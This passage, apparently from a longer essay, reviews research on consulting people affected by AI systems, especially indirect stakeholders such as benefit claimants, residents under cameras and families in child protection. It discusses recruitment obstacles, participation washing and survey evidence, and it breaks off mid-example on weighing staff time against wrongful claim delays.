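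Maas and Moreno Inglés find few requirements to consult affected people in the European Union's AI Act. Its recitals ask providers of AI systems to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and say that organisations deploying high-risk systems "could" involve them. Maas and Moreno Inglés would have the law place an independent person, trained in including stakeholders, in the design process. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and how they responded, and participants could contest the result. Real control would also include the option to refuse the system altogether, which organisers seldom offer. Even with these changes, a few large companies would still own most of the computing power behind AI, so Maas and Moreno Inglés also want to explore cooperatives and other forms of shared ownership.

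They judge participation by a "ladder" that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. On its lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate citizens into supporting a plan. On the middle rungs, officials consult citizens but need not act on the answers, which Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens share or control the decision only on the top rungs. A design study that only consults people is on the middle rungs. If premise 2 gives people a claim to power, premise 4 is false, because consultation does not give them that power.

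If the city promised to do whatever its twelve interviewees agreed on, thousands of other claimants would be subject to people they had never heard of. Wielinga and Buijsman take three tests of a representative from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin: whether the people represented accept the representative, whether the representative resembles them, and whether the representative advances their interests. Elections tend to do well on acceptance and lotteries on resemblance. The twelve interviewees, who answered a notice in the benefits office, have no mandate from other claimants and may have had more time or confidence to reply. They might serve the other claimants' interests well, but those claimants could not replace them if they didn't.

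A defender of premise 4 could make the weaker claim that people are entitled only to be heard. But if every claimant has that entitlement, hearing twelve of them does not meet it for the rest. A public hearing or an open call for comments would come closer to meeting it than any sample, because everyone would at least have the chance to speak.

An organisation that passes off consultation as something more can be accused of "participation washing". Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) make this charge in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, drawing on older examples. In international development, powerful agencies have manufactured the consent of local communities. Some cities have begun to require participation workshops before approving building projects, and these can become performances in which the experts ignore what people tell them.

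Token consultations can often be recognised by their timing. Sharvari Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes organisers who seek comments only after they have defined the problem and chosen a technical approach, so that people can react only to fixed options. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) similarly criticises many participatory AI projects for collecting small suggestions for improving a system while assuming that the system should exist.

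It is still legitimate to interview twelve claimants. Researchers who report only what the twelve said are not pretending to have a mandate, but the city would be if it then announced that it had developed the model "together with claimants". In *Power to the People?*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) also insist on distinguishing participation from consultation, and they would leave some questions about values to democratic institutions and the law. They count refusal and silent protest as forms of participation too, which a study would miss if it reported only its completed interviews.

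### Two reasons to ask that need no right to a say

Even someone who rejects the argument from standing has reason to consult affected people, who know things designers do not. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, warns that AI built without them is more likely to rest on flawed assumptions that cause people to go unpaid or lose benefits. Murphy and Taylor (2023), in *To democratize or not to democratize AI?*, similarly expect local knowledge to make AI more effective and less harmful.

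This reason depends on circumstances. If a team could learn the same facts from appeal records, it would no longer need to ask anyone. Wielinga and Buijsman object that all arguments from better outcomes have this weakness, because they don't settle whether affected people should be included at all. The objection is serious for a theory of what people are owed, but it matters less to a team that only wants to find the faults in its model before the model goes into use.

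A study of this kind needs informative cases. If one claimant in fifty has irregular earnings that the model processes incorrectly, a random sample of twelve claimants has about a 78% chance of including nobody with this problem (0.98 to the power of 12). The researchers would do better to look for people with irregular earnings, children who live with them half the week or a recent change of address, and to continue until interviews reveal no new problems. Twelve interviews might then be plenty, since a single well-documented case can reveal a fault.

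The other reason is that a trade-off is unfair when only those who gain from it decide the terms. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose pollution drifts into Bolivia. If the Peruvians decide alone, they weigh their own jobs against Bolivians' health. But a joint vote might be no better, because her example has 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians, and nearly all the Peruvians might vote for the factories. She suggests that an international commission could be fairer if it heard representatives of both sides and let them appeal, even though neither side would have a vote. Fairness in this sense requires decision makers to give proper weight to the losses, which almost every moral theory already demands.

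To weigh losses, researchers need to know how many people would suffer them and how serious the losses would be. They cannot learn this from twelve cases, whether chosen carefully or at random. If half of a random sample of twelve opposed a feature, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 385 people.

The sample must also represent the right population. In an invented city with 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 claim the benefit, a random sample of 1,000 adults would contain about 20 claimants, so the average would mostly reflect the other 980. Researchers should therefore also survey a representative sample of claimants and report their answers separately. They should ask how badly a wrongful investigation would hurt, because a count of objections does not measure severity.

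On the argument from standing, affected people need real decision power, which even a large study sample cannot give them. They would need to be able to reject the model, choose the people who approve it, or appeal to someone who can change it. Wielinga and Buijsman think such power belongs mainly in governance, where people decide whether and on what terms to use a system. Taking part in governance requires less work than helping to design a system and is more likely to serve the participants' own ends.

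A project can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A claimants' council with a veto would have power but might never hear about the irregular earnings. A survey could measure precisely how many claimants object to a feature but miss a fault that none of its questions covered.

### What consultation costs the people consulted

Being consulted takes time, and researchers looking for informative cases ask for the most time from the people whom systems have treated worst. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be accessible. The benefit may also go to someone else, such as the owner of an AI product, who can introduce it more smoothly after a committee of affected people has pointed out the problems.

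Much of this work goes unnoticed. Sloane and colleagues point out that people who classify photographs to prove they are human are also labelling data for machine learning, usually without pay. They also describe how Google, hoping to balance its datasets, sent contractors into the streets to collect selfies from members of minority groups in return for nominal rewards.

Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants, which they think would make the work no more exploitative than other paid labour. But many people on unemployment benefits are unable to work, and may be unable to take part in a study for the same reasons, even if they are paid. Some may also worry that the payment will count as income and reduce their benefit.

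Participants may also have to reveal private information. An interviewer who wants to find out why a model got a claim wrong may have to ask about earnings, debts, health and who sleeps in the house. Claimants may reasonably fear that their answers will reach the benefits office, particularly if the city is paying for the study. Wielinga and Buijsman note that people may find it hard to refuse an invitation from an institution that controls important parts of their lives, or may worry that others will be harmed if they stay silent. Some who do take part are not believed. Pohlhaus gives the example of people of colour who are invited to talk about everyday slights and then have to prove that each one was not a misunderstanding.

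Finally, an organisation can present participants as having agreed. If a claimant told the researchers to scrap the model, the city can still include them when it says it "consulted twelve claimants", and they can do little to undo this. Publishing the objections along with the number of interviews would help, as would letting participants check how the city describes their part in the project. But if claimants can no longer change the design, Wielinga and Buijsman think it is unfair to ask them to participate, and that the city should find another way to take their interests into account.

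## Why indirect stakeholders are hard to include

Indirect stakeholders are hard to consult because nobody has a list of them, many do not know that a system affects them, and some have good reason to distrust whoever is asking. Even when staff at the organisation that builds or buys the system know whom it affects, they may have little reason to involve those people.

### People whom no customer list names

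A company that sells software knows its customers and can usually reach its users through their accounts, but it has no such record of the people its customers use the software on. The supplier of a fraud model may know which caseworkers log in but never learn which claimants they investigate, let alone which children or landlords suffer when a claimant's payments stop.

The usual methods do little to fill this gap. *So who is impacted anyway* (Müller, Hussain and Grundy, 2022) reports interviews with seven software professionals about how they identify indirect stakeholders. They mentioned brainstorming, personas (invented people who represent a type of user) and interviews in which each person suggests others to talk to. Nobody developed these methods for indirect stakeholders, and some cannot work because a team can interview only people it has already identified. Those people may not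 lead it to the rest. A caseworker might suggest a colleague or a claimant, but would probably not think of the claimant's landlord.

Formal standards are not much more help. ISO 29148, which covers software requirements, requires developers to identify all stakeholders with a "legitimate interest" in a system, but it does not define a legitimate interest or give a method for finding the people who have one. Müller and colleagues also looked through other handbooks and guidelines that the interviewees suggested and found no concrete method in them.

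### People who do not know about the system

People affected by a system can come forward only if they know it exists. In 2020, police in the United States arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him. Müller and colleagues use his case to illustrate how software can affect people who do not know it exists. Before the arrest, someone in that position has no reason to answer an invitation to discuss the system. One case is not enough to establish how common this lack of awareness is, but it is probably common with any system that works in the background, such as a model that scores benefit claims.

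In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani and colleagues interviewed twelve people about what they knew of their own part in AI and what they could do about it. They use "secondary stakeholders" to mean people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one. The interviewees were data workers, activists, researchers and developers, and none took part as someone a system had judged, so the term is not equivalent to "indirect stakeholder". Their experience is still relevant because they were often badly informed despite having closer contact with AI than most claimants or pedestrians do.

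Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs, each of which requires the ones below it. The lowest rung is being informed, which means understanding enough to decide whether to take part. The second is consent, which means being able to agree or refuse without coercion. The highest is agency, which means being able to influence what comes of one's participation.

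A paid content moderator, whom the researchers call Fiona, did not give informed consent to her work. She did not realise that it was training an AI system. Her recruiters had shown her samples and told her the work might be slightly challenging, but she then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. A volunteer moderator called Sabrina knew that companies used her community's posts to train language models, though many of her fellow moderators did not. She objected, but she could refuse only by leaving a community that meant a great deal to her.

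Another interviewee, Falen, had a much better experience. She labels therapy sessions for a mental health company, knows what the labels are for, and can turn down a session she finds too distressing. Her employer can offer this choice because it knows who she is and deals with her individually.

It is hard to ask millions of strangers for consent. Maddie, a researcher who often trains models on public datasets, believes the people who wrote the text should be able to give or withhold consent, but she sees no way to ask each of them. Instead, she writes articles about language models for the public, though she cannot tell whether they reach anyone whose data she uses. The same problem arises with people whom chatbot users discuss. A developer cannot contact every former partner mentioned in a conversation, and trying to identify them would itself invade their privacy.

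### The organised and the available

Even when researchers know which groups to look for, they tend to recruit the members who are easiest to reach. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 37 AI projects recruited outside participants. People who would use the system took part in 24 of the projects, people who created or labelled data in 23, and people about whom the system would make decisions in 14. A project could count in more than one category.

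The reviewers chose the projects to cover a wide variety of methods, so 14 out of 37 is not an estimate for the field. But even among these projects, which were picked for involving outsiders, most did not involve the people the system would judge. The developers of one tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients. The reviewers list this among the cases where people were hard to engage and had a less direct relationship to the system, so being indirect stakeholders was part of the reason patients were left out.

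Most commonly, projects recruited through organisations, as 22 did. A charity already has its members' trust and contact details, and may have staff who can arrange meetings. However, it can introduce researchers only to people it already deals with, and its staff may put forward those who speak confidently. A claimant who deals with the benefits office without a charity's help will probably not hear about the study.

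Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers with experience of such projects, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks. One, who works for a non-profit, often approached strangers instead, saying that using personal networks was easier but led to conversations with "the same people with the same interests". Strangers frequently do not reply. Another interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a single collaboration.

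Readers of the resulting papers often cannot tell who was missing from the study. For 20 of the 37 projects, the published accounts left out how the team recruited one or more of the groups that took part. Researchers also seldom report who refused to take part.

A study in Rotterdam shows how much patience can help with these problems. For *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced*, van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues (2026) spent about a year and a half studying public safety and AI with residents of Lombardijen, a neighbourhood in the south of the city. They chose the neighbourhood partly because recorded crime was stable while residents' sense of safety had fallen sharply since 2018. The authorities had long neglected the area, yet researchers kept coming to study its problems.

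The team first sought out "gatekeepers" who could introduce them to residents: a civil servant whose job was to link residents with the city, a district manager, the leader of a neighbourhood watch group and a member of the neighbourhood council. On the gatekeepers' advice, the researchers picked up litter, joined the neighbourhood watch on its rounds and baked cakes for local events before asking for data. They then held two workshops for residents and students, which drew 12 and 18 people.

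Later they interviewed residents and others about AI-powered cameras. Almost all the interviewees came from the workshops, the neighbourhood watch or the litter-picking group. So even this slow and considerate approach mainly reached residents who were already active. People who patrol the streets may well feel differently about cameras than people who expect the cameras to be pointed at them.

### A system that is hard to judge in advance

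Some residents of Lombardijen misunderstood even the ordinary cameras already in their streets. They were often disappointed to learn that the cameras did not mean someone was watching live and ready to respond, and that the city could not use the footage to punish every kind of nuisance. Researchers who ask only whether residents support the cameras would count someone as in favour even if they approve because they wrongly believe help will come at once.

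Respondents know even less about a system that doesn't exist yet. A claimant may have a clear view about wrongly losing a payment but no idea how often a proposed model would make that mistake, or whether a caseworker would catch it. Researchers can make a proposal easier to imagine with prototypes, films or worked cases, but these take effort to prepare.

Lack of technical knowledge cannot be the whole reason teams leave affected people out, because many of the people they do consult lack it too. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric et al., 2024) reports interviews with eleven practitioners who worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, mostly in social security. The practitioners said that policy-makers and the civil servants who used the systems often could not interpret a model's limitations and relied on developers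 to judge whether it was fair. Even a manager with a technical background admitted to sometimes not understanding the bias analysis. The projects still included policy-makers and civil servants, and the usual remedy was to explain more to them.

### Reasons to distrust the people asking

Residents of Lombardijen had reported problems to the city, which did not fix them, and had taken part in studies whose results they never saw. Rotterdam South had also suffered disproportionately from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Van Iersel and colleagues argue that distrust is a reasonable response to this history. People with little time or money have reason to be careful about giving either to the kind of project that has never benefited them.

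Research can also harm a neighbourhood. A study that documents rats, crime or rubbish may add to the area's bad reputation, even if unintentionally. Its readers may include prospective residents and politicians.

A university may have some of the same history with a community as a government does. Kim and colleagues interviewed one researcher who described always working in the aftermath of whatever the university had already done to a community. People may therefore refuse to take part because of what they think of the university, and researchers may learn little from a refusal about whether the person cares about the system.

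Distrust also affects the answers of people who do agree to an interview. Many residents in the Lombardijen interviews said they could have taken a stronger ethical stance on smart cameras but did not bother, because they expected the technology to arrive whatever they thought. A survey would probably record these people as having no strong opinion, and a designer could easily mistake that for acceptance.

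The team's efforts won some trust. Residents came back for later events and agreed to interviews that had little to do with their own main concerns. But one resident telephoned to say that, despite the researchers' good intentions, the outcome would be "another report that ends up in a drawer at city hall". van Iersel and colleagues concede that their research led to no effective change. They also regret not paying participants, since the others involved, from researchers to city officials, were typically there as part of a paid job.

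### Whom companies choose to involve

These obstacles arise only when somebody tries to include affected people. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, investigated whether commercial developers try. They first analysed 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International, to find out why they recommend involving stakeholders. They excluded companies' own guidance. Of the 29 organisations, 26 hoped to give affected people more power over decisions, 26 wanted developers to understand the setting in which a system would operate, and 22 cited better anticipation of risks.

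The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them, for about an hour each. Most survey questions concerned one specific system that the respondent had worked on, because people who answer in general terms may describe good practice instead of what they did. The respondents reported which groups they expected the system to affect and which they had involved:

| Group | Share of all respondents who involved it | Share among those who expected the system to affect it | Share among those who did not |
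|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 58% | 62% | 45% |
| Affected non-users | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| General public | 4% | 8% | 2% |

Practitioners often knew that their systems had wider effects. Of all respondents, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, and 28% said it affected the general public. But Kallina and colleagues found that practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group, and this held for every group in the table.

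This result is weaker evidence than it seems. About 6 of the 42 practitioners who expected their system to affect non-users involved them, compared with about 8 of the 88 who did not expect this. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 7 percentage points lower to 17 points higher among those who expected an effect. The data are therefore compatible with expected impact making no difference or a large one. It is clearer that most practitioners who expected an effect on non-users, about 36 of the 42, did not involve any.

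The respondents were also a convenience sample, meaning the researchers chose people they could easily reach rather than sampling at random. They recruited 99 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the rest through their own online networks. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so they used related filters and screening questions. Of the respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and 78% had worked on AI systems for three years or less.

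The 11% figure is therefore not an estimate for the AI industry, and it could be too high or too low. The researchers mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting, which probably attracted practitioners interested in it, so the true figure may be lower. But junior staff may not know whom their colleagues consulted, which would make the reported figure too low. Neither problem seems likely to explain the large gap between 58% and 11%.

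The practitioners' motives better explain why indirect stakeholders are left out. When asked why they involved stakeholders, 58% chose understanding their needs, 48% chose making the system easier to use and 41% chose a better fit with customers' expectations. Only 11% chose giving agency to the people the system affects. A company can pursue the first three aims well just by talking to its users. Executives and lawyers were also much more likely than ethics staff to decide whom to involve.

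Timing also works against non-users. Developers mostly involved outsiders by having them test prototypes (42%) or usability (41%), when a system's purpose is usually already fixed. In a usability test, a claimant cannot tell the developers whether a caseworker's screen is easy to read, and has no opportunity to raise doubts about scoring people at all. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or with affected non-users.

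Some companies may prefer not to know what indirect stakeholders think. Eight of the ten interviewees said that commercial interests could conflict with what stakeholders told them, and seven said that the findings might contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group but found that management cared about the bad press, and also described pressure to produce the answers that management wanted.

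### Deadlines, customers and public bodies

Software professionals who worry about indirect stakeholders are often unable to act on that concern in their projects. One interviewee told Müller and colleagues that involving such people was often unrealistic within a project's constraints and that government bodies should protect them instead, but acknowledged that some communities have no strong representatives. Another blamed the industry's focus on revenue and on building new capabilities. A requirements engineer said that technical experts had dismissed her methods for identifying people's needs as "academic".

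Customers can make indirect stakeholders easier to include. Two business analysts, both in more strictly regulated industries, said their customers were usually aware of indirect stakeholders, partly because overlooking them could lead to incomplete requirements and expensive changes later. However, the study included only seven interviews, and the researchers had asked every participant to discuss an article about Robert Williams's arrest, which may have made them more likely to call the neglect of indirect stakeholders a problem.

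Dankloff and colleagues concluded from their interviews that citizens are "structurally absent" at every stage of a public-sector system's life, even though a public body might be expected to include them more because it has no product to sell them. Developers were the most prominent participants at most stages, and they took on decisions for which they sometimes lacked knowledge of the policy area.

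The practitioners did not think this was ideal, and several wanted citizens to be more involved. They said they had no established way of working with citizens, and some expected hostility. One product owner at a municipality said consultations with a citizen council were usually conflict-based, and found it hard to get the members out of "anger mode". Another interviewee complained that a council had rejected a model out of a general dislike of technology. Similarly, the Amsterdam civil servant believed that the council that advised against the city's benefits model had not understood it. If officials treat a refusal as a failed consultation, they have a reason to avoid the next one.

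Dankloff and colleagues did not interview any citizens, so nobody from the councils could explain the anger. The researchers had asked participants to suggest further interviewees, but none suggested a citizen. The researchers also set out to study communication among the people who build and use the systems, so they were less likely to hear about contact with the public. The phrase "structurally absent" therefore describes how eleven insiders saw their projects and cannot establish how often Dutch public bodies consult citizens.

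### When the buyer is the police

The interests of customers and affected people can differ most when a tool is meant to hold the customer accountable. American police officers wear body cameras partly so that the public can hold them to account, but departments record far more footage than anyone can review, and AI could analyse it. Graham, Alcocer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* that police departments have the money to buy such tools and can choose among them, so developers have an economic incentive to follow police priorities. Developers have much less incentive to follow the priorities of the drivers in the footage.

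Developers commonly use "stakeholder" to mean a user or customer. Under that definition, the police alone would define what counts as a respectful traffic stop. Graham and colleagues argue that the public is the most important stakeholder, because officers exercise power on its behalf and the tool exists to hold them accountable to it.

Police departments also tend to own the footage that developers need for training. By refusing to cooperate, they can come close to vetoing a project whose questions they dislike, even if the developer sincerely wants to serve the public.

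For their project on traffic stops in Los Angeles, Graham and colleagues surveyed residents and held interviews and focus groups with residents, community organisations and police officers. They credit three advantages for making this possible: funding from non-profit and government sources, a mandate from the civilian board that oversees the police department, and the support of the department's leaders. Few commercial developers have all three.

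### What money and time would change

More money and time would help recruitment most. The researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed found community projects harder to fund than work on defence or security, and they needed money for their partner organisations as well as for themselves. One researcher left out a relevant group because logistics such as ethics board approval could have added years to the study, but later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. With a longer timetable, the researcher might have been able to include that group. Payment and flexible hours would also help people who cannot spare an evening, though payment can cause problems for those on benefits.

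Money would also pay for clearer explanations and, in some cases, for telling people that a system exists. A benefits office has the address of every claimant its model scores and could write to all of them, but no realistic budget would allow a chatbot developer to find everyone its users discuss. More money would only partly help with identifying indirect stakeholders, since it would give a team time to search but not a proven way to do it.

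Building trust takes time and may still fail. The residents of Lombardijen could see that the researchers were making an effort, but they doubted whether the city would act on their answers, and the researchers could not promise that it would. Even a good working relationship may have little lasting effect. Three of the five researchers in the recruitment study reported that non-profit partners were no longer using the algorithms built for them, in some cases because the project had ended and the researchers had moved on.

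Extra money would help least with incentives. A company that involves people to please its customers would probably spend a larger research budget on involving more customers. In Los Angeles, outside funding paid for the surveys and interviews, but the researchers still needed the police department's agreement to access its footage. Practitioners also told Kallina and colleagues that a major difficulty was getting coworkers to act on what stakeholders said, and a bigger study would not solve that.

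Regulation might do more, because it gives companies a self-interested reason to look beyond their customers. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 17% of practitioners working on systems for regulated industries had involved affected non-users (about 10 of 58), compared with 5% of those in other industries (about 3 of 62). These numbers are small, and the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making fifteen comparisons. The two groups differed more clearly in their use of lawyers and outside risk assessors, so regulated companies may be responding to the law mainly by hiring experts.

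## What a study of users alone misses

Researchers can find out what a study of users misses by asking users and other affected people about the same system and comparing their answers. They have done this for crime maps, public cameras and child protection, though some of the studies are small and some participants belonged to both groups.

### Improving a tool and questioning its purpose

Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, compared how police officers and residents of Milwaukee responded to a crime map. They built an application resembling those that police departments use to decide where to patrol. It took the city's records of robbery, larceny and vehicle theft from 2012 to 2017 and drew a heatmap for one type of crime in one month. The method, kernel density estimation, replaces each recorded crime with a small hill centred on the spot where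 it happened, then adds the hills together:

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here n is the number of crimes, the xᵢ are their locations, and K is the shape of the hill. Wide hills merge neighbouring crimes into one large hotspot, while narrow hills produce many small hotspots, so the result depends partly on the width somebody chooses.

Between May and August 2019, 60 people tried the application: seven police officers, 14 people with a technical background and 39 other residents, whom the researchers call community members. Each participant estimated the number of hotspots on three maps, placed five circles to show where patrol cars should go, and then gave an interview.

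None of the officers changed the map's settings, even when the researchers urged them to. They placed their circles close together so that patrols could back each other up, while most other participants spread theirs out to cover more neighbourhoods. In the interviews, the officers asked for district boundaries, links between different types of crime, and information from investigations on the ground.

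Many community members doubted the reasons for having the map at all. They wondered whether police would use it to prevent crime or to find places to write more tickets. One thought police should concentrate on violence and harassment instead of theft. Others distrusted the police reports behind such maps because bystanders' videos had contradicted official accounts of arrests. A technical participant described a feedback loop in which extra officers write extra tickets, and police then use the new data to send even more officers to the same place.

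A developer who interviewed only the officers could have added every feature they wanted without considering whether theft should determine where police patrol. But the two groups' views overlapped. One officer said that callers sometimes report a black person as suspicious but can't say why, and that police still have to respond. Some community members liked the map and thought it would help them choose a home or a school district. Haque and colleagues mostly report themes instead of counting how many people raised each concern, and 49 of their 60 participants were 30 or younger. The study gives good examples of what officers and residents each noticed, but it can't show how often a police-only study would miss residents' objections.

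The questions researchers ask also affect what they hear. Two studies of child protection in the United States illustrate this. Some agencies there use predictive risk models to help workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The models use government records to estimate how likely a child is to come to harm. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with the system, agency staff and service providers. They found that distrust of the existing system made participants less comfortable with algorithms, and they recommended greater transparency and better communication.

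In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether child welfare agencies should use predictive models at all. They held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in child protection. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed.

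Stapleton and colleagues point out that the earlier researchers had worked with an agency and asked about specific design choices. Stapleton's team asked more open questions, and their participants suggested using the data to evaluate agencies instead of families. One argued that six past cases on a family's record show six occasions when the agency failed to help. Others wanted software that would advise people who must report suspected abuse, such as teachers and doctors, on when not to report, or wanted the money to go directly to families. A workshop about which data a model should use has no obvious place for such proposals, even if every affected group attends.

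### Harms that users may not see

Parents in these workshops said that asking for help could lead to an investigation. One called a domestic violence hotline, and the agency then investigated her and removed her child. Another said that communities hide their struggles for this reason. Some participants, including parents and workers, therefore worried about using predictive models even to offer families support. A caseworker who studies only the families known to the agency could easily overlook those who avoid it.

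Affected people may also read a message differently than its designers intended. Chouldechova (2020) reports in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, a set of slides on the earlier research, that participants approved of offering young mothers services such as home visits. But they considered it a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of having their child removed, and a bigger threat if the chance was four in five. They also opposed any mention of a statistical tool. An agency might have included these details to be open with the mother. Leaving them out could make the offer more welcome, but would also conceal how the agency had chosen her.

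Designers may know even less about people in an emergency. Some hospitals now record voice and video while staff resuscitate a child, so that AI can document the treatment, assess the team or learn from the footage. De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Is in the Room?* that the people who build and deploy these systems have shaped them with little input from the clinicians, parents and children being recorded. Clinicians can be users, because the system may write their notes, but it also records them at work.

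The same recording of a child's resuscitation can serve as a medical record, teaching material and training data for a model, and a parent who accepts one of these uses may refuse another. De Masi and colleagues suggest that hospitals contact the family within 48 hours, ask about each use separately, and restrict the footage as much as possible until the family answers. They cite research in which live video reassured some parents but also risked distressing them again. The children may later learn that a company or hospital used the footage to train a model, and hardly anyone has studied how they would feel about that.

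Clinicians could also warn designers about a flaw in the data. People may behave differently when they know someone is watching. One study of hand hygiene that the paper cites recorded 3.75 events an hour when clinicians were being watched and 1.48 when they were not. An AI system that learns from recorded emergencies may therefore learn how teams behave on camera, which would be a problem for the hospital as well as for the people in the footage.

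*Who Is in the Room?* is a position paper and contains no new interviews or measurements. It cites a review that screened 819 articles and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with value sensitive design for AI in healthcare. Many of the other 810 were probably irrelevant, as literature search results usually are, so the count doesn't show how many projects neglected the people they affected. The paper makes a good case for asking families about the recordings, but designers can't learn from it what most families would say.

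### The same camera from two positions

Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006), in *The Watcher and the Watched*, tested more directly whether people judge a system differently when they use it. They mounted a camera on a university building above a plaza and showed the live view on a large screen in an office inside. The screen was part of a separate experiment on whether a picture of the outdoors could give office workers some of the benefits of a real window. That experiment measured the workers' mood, task performance and recovery from stress, none of which would reveal whether people in the plaza minded being on the screen.

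The researchers therefore surveyed 750 people in the plaza. They explained that the camera captured recognisable faces and gestures, then asked people how they felt about it, whether it violated their privacy and where it would be all right to show the pictures. About 22% thought the display violated their privacy. When asked about seven possible locations for the screen, from an office in the building to millions of homes around the world, 55% objected to at least one.

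They also interviewed 120 people, in four groups of 15 men and 15 women. One group was in the plaza and another was in the office watching the screen. The other two groups were in the same office, one with a real window and one with a closed curtain, and had to imagine the screen. The table gives the percentages of people in the plaza and people watching the screen who said each practice was "not all right".

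| Practice | Men watching | Men in the plaza | Women watching | Women in the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the view in a windowless office in the building | 0% | 13% | 27% | 29% |
| Showing it in an apartment half a mile away | 0% | 21% | 53% | 47% |
| Showing it in thousands of local homes | 7% | 27% | 47% | 50% |
| Recording the video | 53% | 60% | 79% | 93% |

Across the seven places, men watching the screen objected significantly less than men in the plaza, while women objected about equally often in both positions. The researchers suggest that women feel more vulnerable, for instance to stalking, and have this concern in more of their roles, but did not test this explanation.

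A company that tested the screen in an all-male office might have concluded that hardly anyone minded where the pictures were shown. None of the 15 men watching objected to showing the pictures in the nearby apartment, compared with 37% of the 384 men surveyed in the plaza. If half the office workers had been women, the company would probably have heard the objection. A trial in either office would have revealed the widespread dislike of recording. And when interviewers asked directly whether the display violated privacy, the people watching were at least as likely to say yes as the people in the plaza.

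The plaza survey also found that, contrary to common sense, a larger audience can draw fewer objections. Among the 39% of respondents whose answers varied with the location, 80% objected to showing the pictures in a single nearby apartment, but only 66% objected to showing them in thousands of local homes. A designer who reduced the number of viewers to protect privacy might have made these people more uncomfortable. The researchers' explanation, based on the interviews, is that with more people watching, someone is more likely to be able to help in an emergency.

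The interview groups were small, and 90% of the interviewees were between 18 and 25. Friedman and colleagues accept that asking so much about privacy may have made people seem more worried than they were. Attitudes may also have changed since 2006, now that cameras are much more common. The University of Washington's press release *when it comes to privacy gender matters* (2006) mentions a follow-up in Stockholm with a similar pattern, but that study is just as old.

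### What affected people may get wrong

People affected by a system can mispredict what it will do even when they are right about what matters to them. Many participants in the 2022 child-protection workshops expected predictive models to increase the surveillance of poor and Black families. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested one such tool in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of workers deciding which reported families to investigate could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen group of families, but not for the rest. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted the risk of a child entering foster care within two years.

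Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury when workers had access to the score, although the overall investigation rate stayed the same. Workers with the tool also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at a rate similar to other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills advise caution about this finding because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

The trial is good evidence against the view that these tools inevitably increase surveillance or fail to help children. But it covered only one tool in one county, where workers could ignore the score. It did not test whether giving families money would have helped more, and hospital records cannot show what an investigation is like for a parent. Families that the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

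The workshops had also left out some people with a great deal at stake. Over a third of the participants came through an organisation for parents affected by the system, and few had been in foster care themselves. A child who needs protection may want an investigation that the parents fear. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Which Humans?* that designers need to involve foster youth and foster families as well as caseworkers, because leaving them out can lead to decisions that harm young people.

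Many researchers in human-computer interaction have nonetheless moved in the direction the workshop participants wanted. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), they increasingly favour tools that help workers build on a family's strengths over models that predict its failings. The trial does not show that this is a mistake, because it compared having a predictive score with having none and did not test a strengths-based tool.

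### Who pays for the time saved

Designers may know all the relevant facts and still settle a trade-off in favour of the people they consulted. Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe this problem in *Aligned with Whom?* by distinguishing direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, considering the welfare of everyone it affects. They use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so in a benefits office the operator would be the office and the caseworkers would be users.

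Direct and social alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated by the beneficiary. Korinek and Balwit give the examples of surveillance and of software that unfairly rejects loan applicants. Social alignment requires accounting for externalities but not eliminating all of them, since a system that harms some people may still be worth using if its benefits are large enough.

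Suppose a benefits office uses a model to select claims for checking and can run it at one of two settings. In this invented example, setting A saves staff 200 hours a month more than setting B, even after subtracting the time they spend correcting mistakes. However, setting A also wrongly delays 45 more claims. If v is the harm that one wrongful delay does to a claimant, expressed in staff hours, then the net benefit of choosing A over B is:

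200 − 45v

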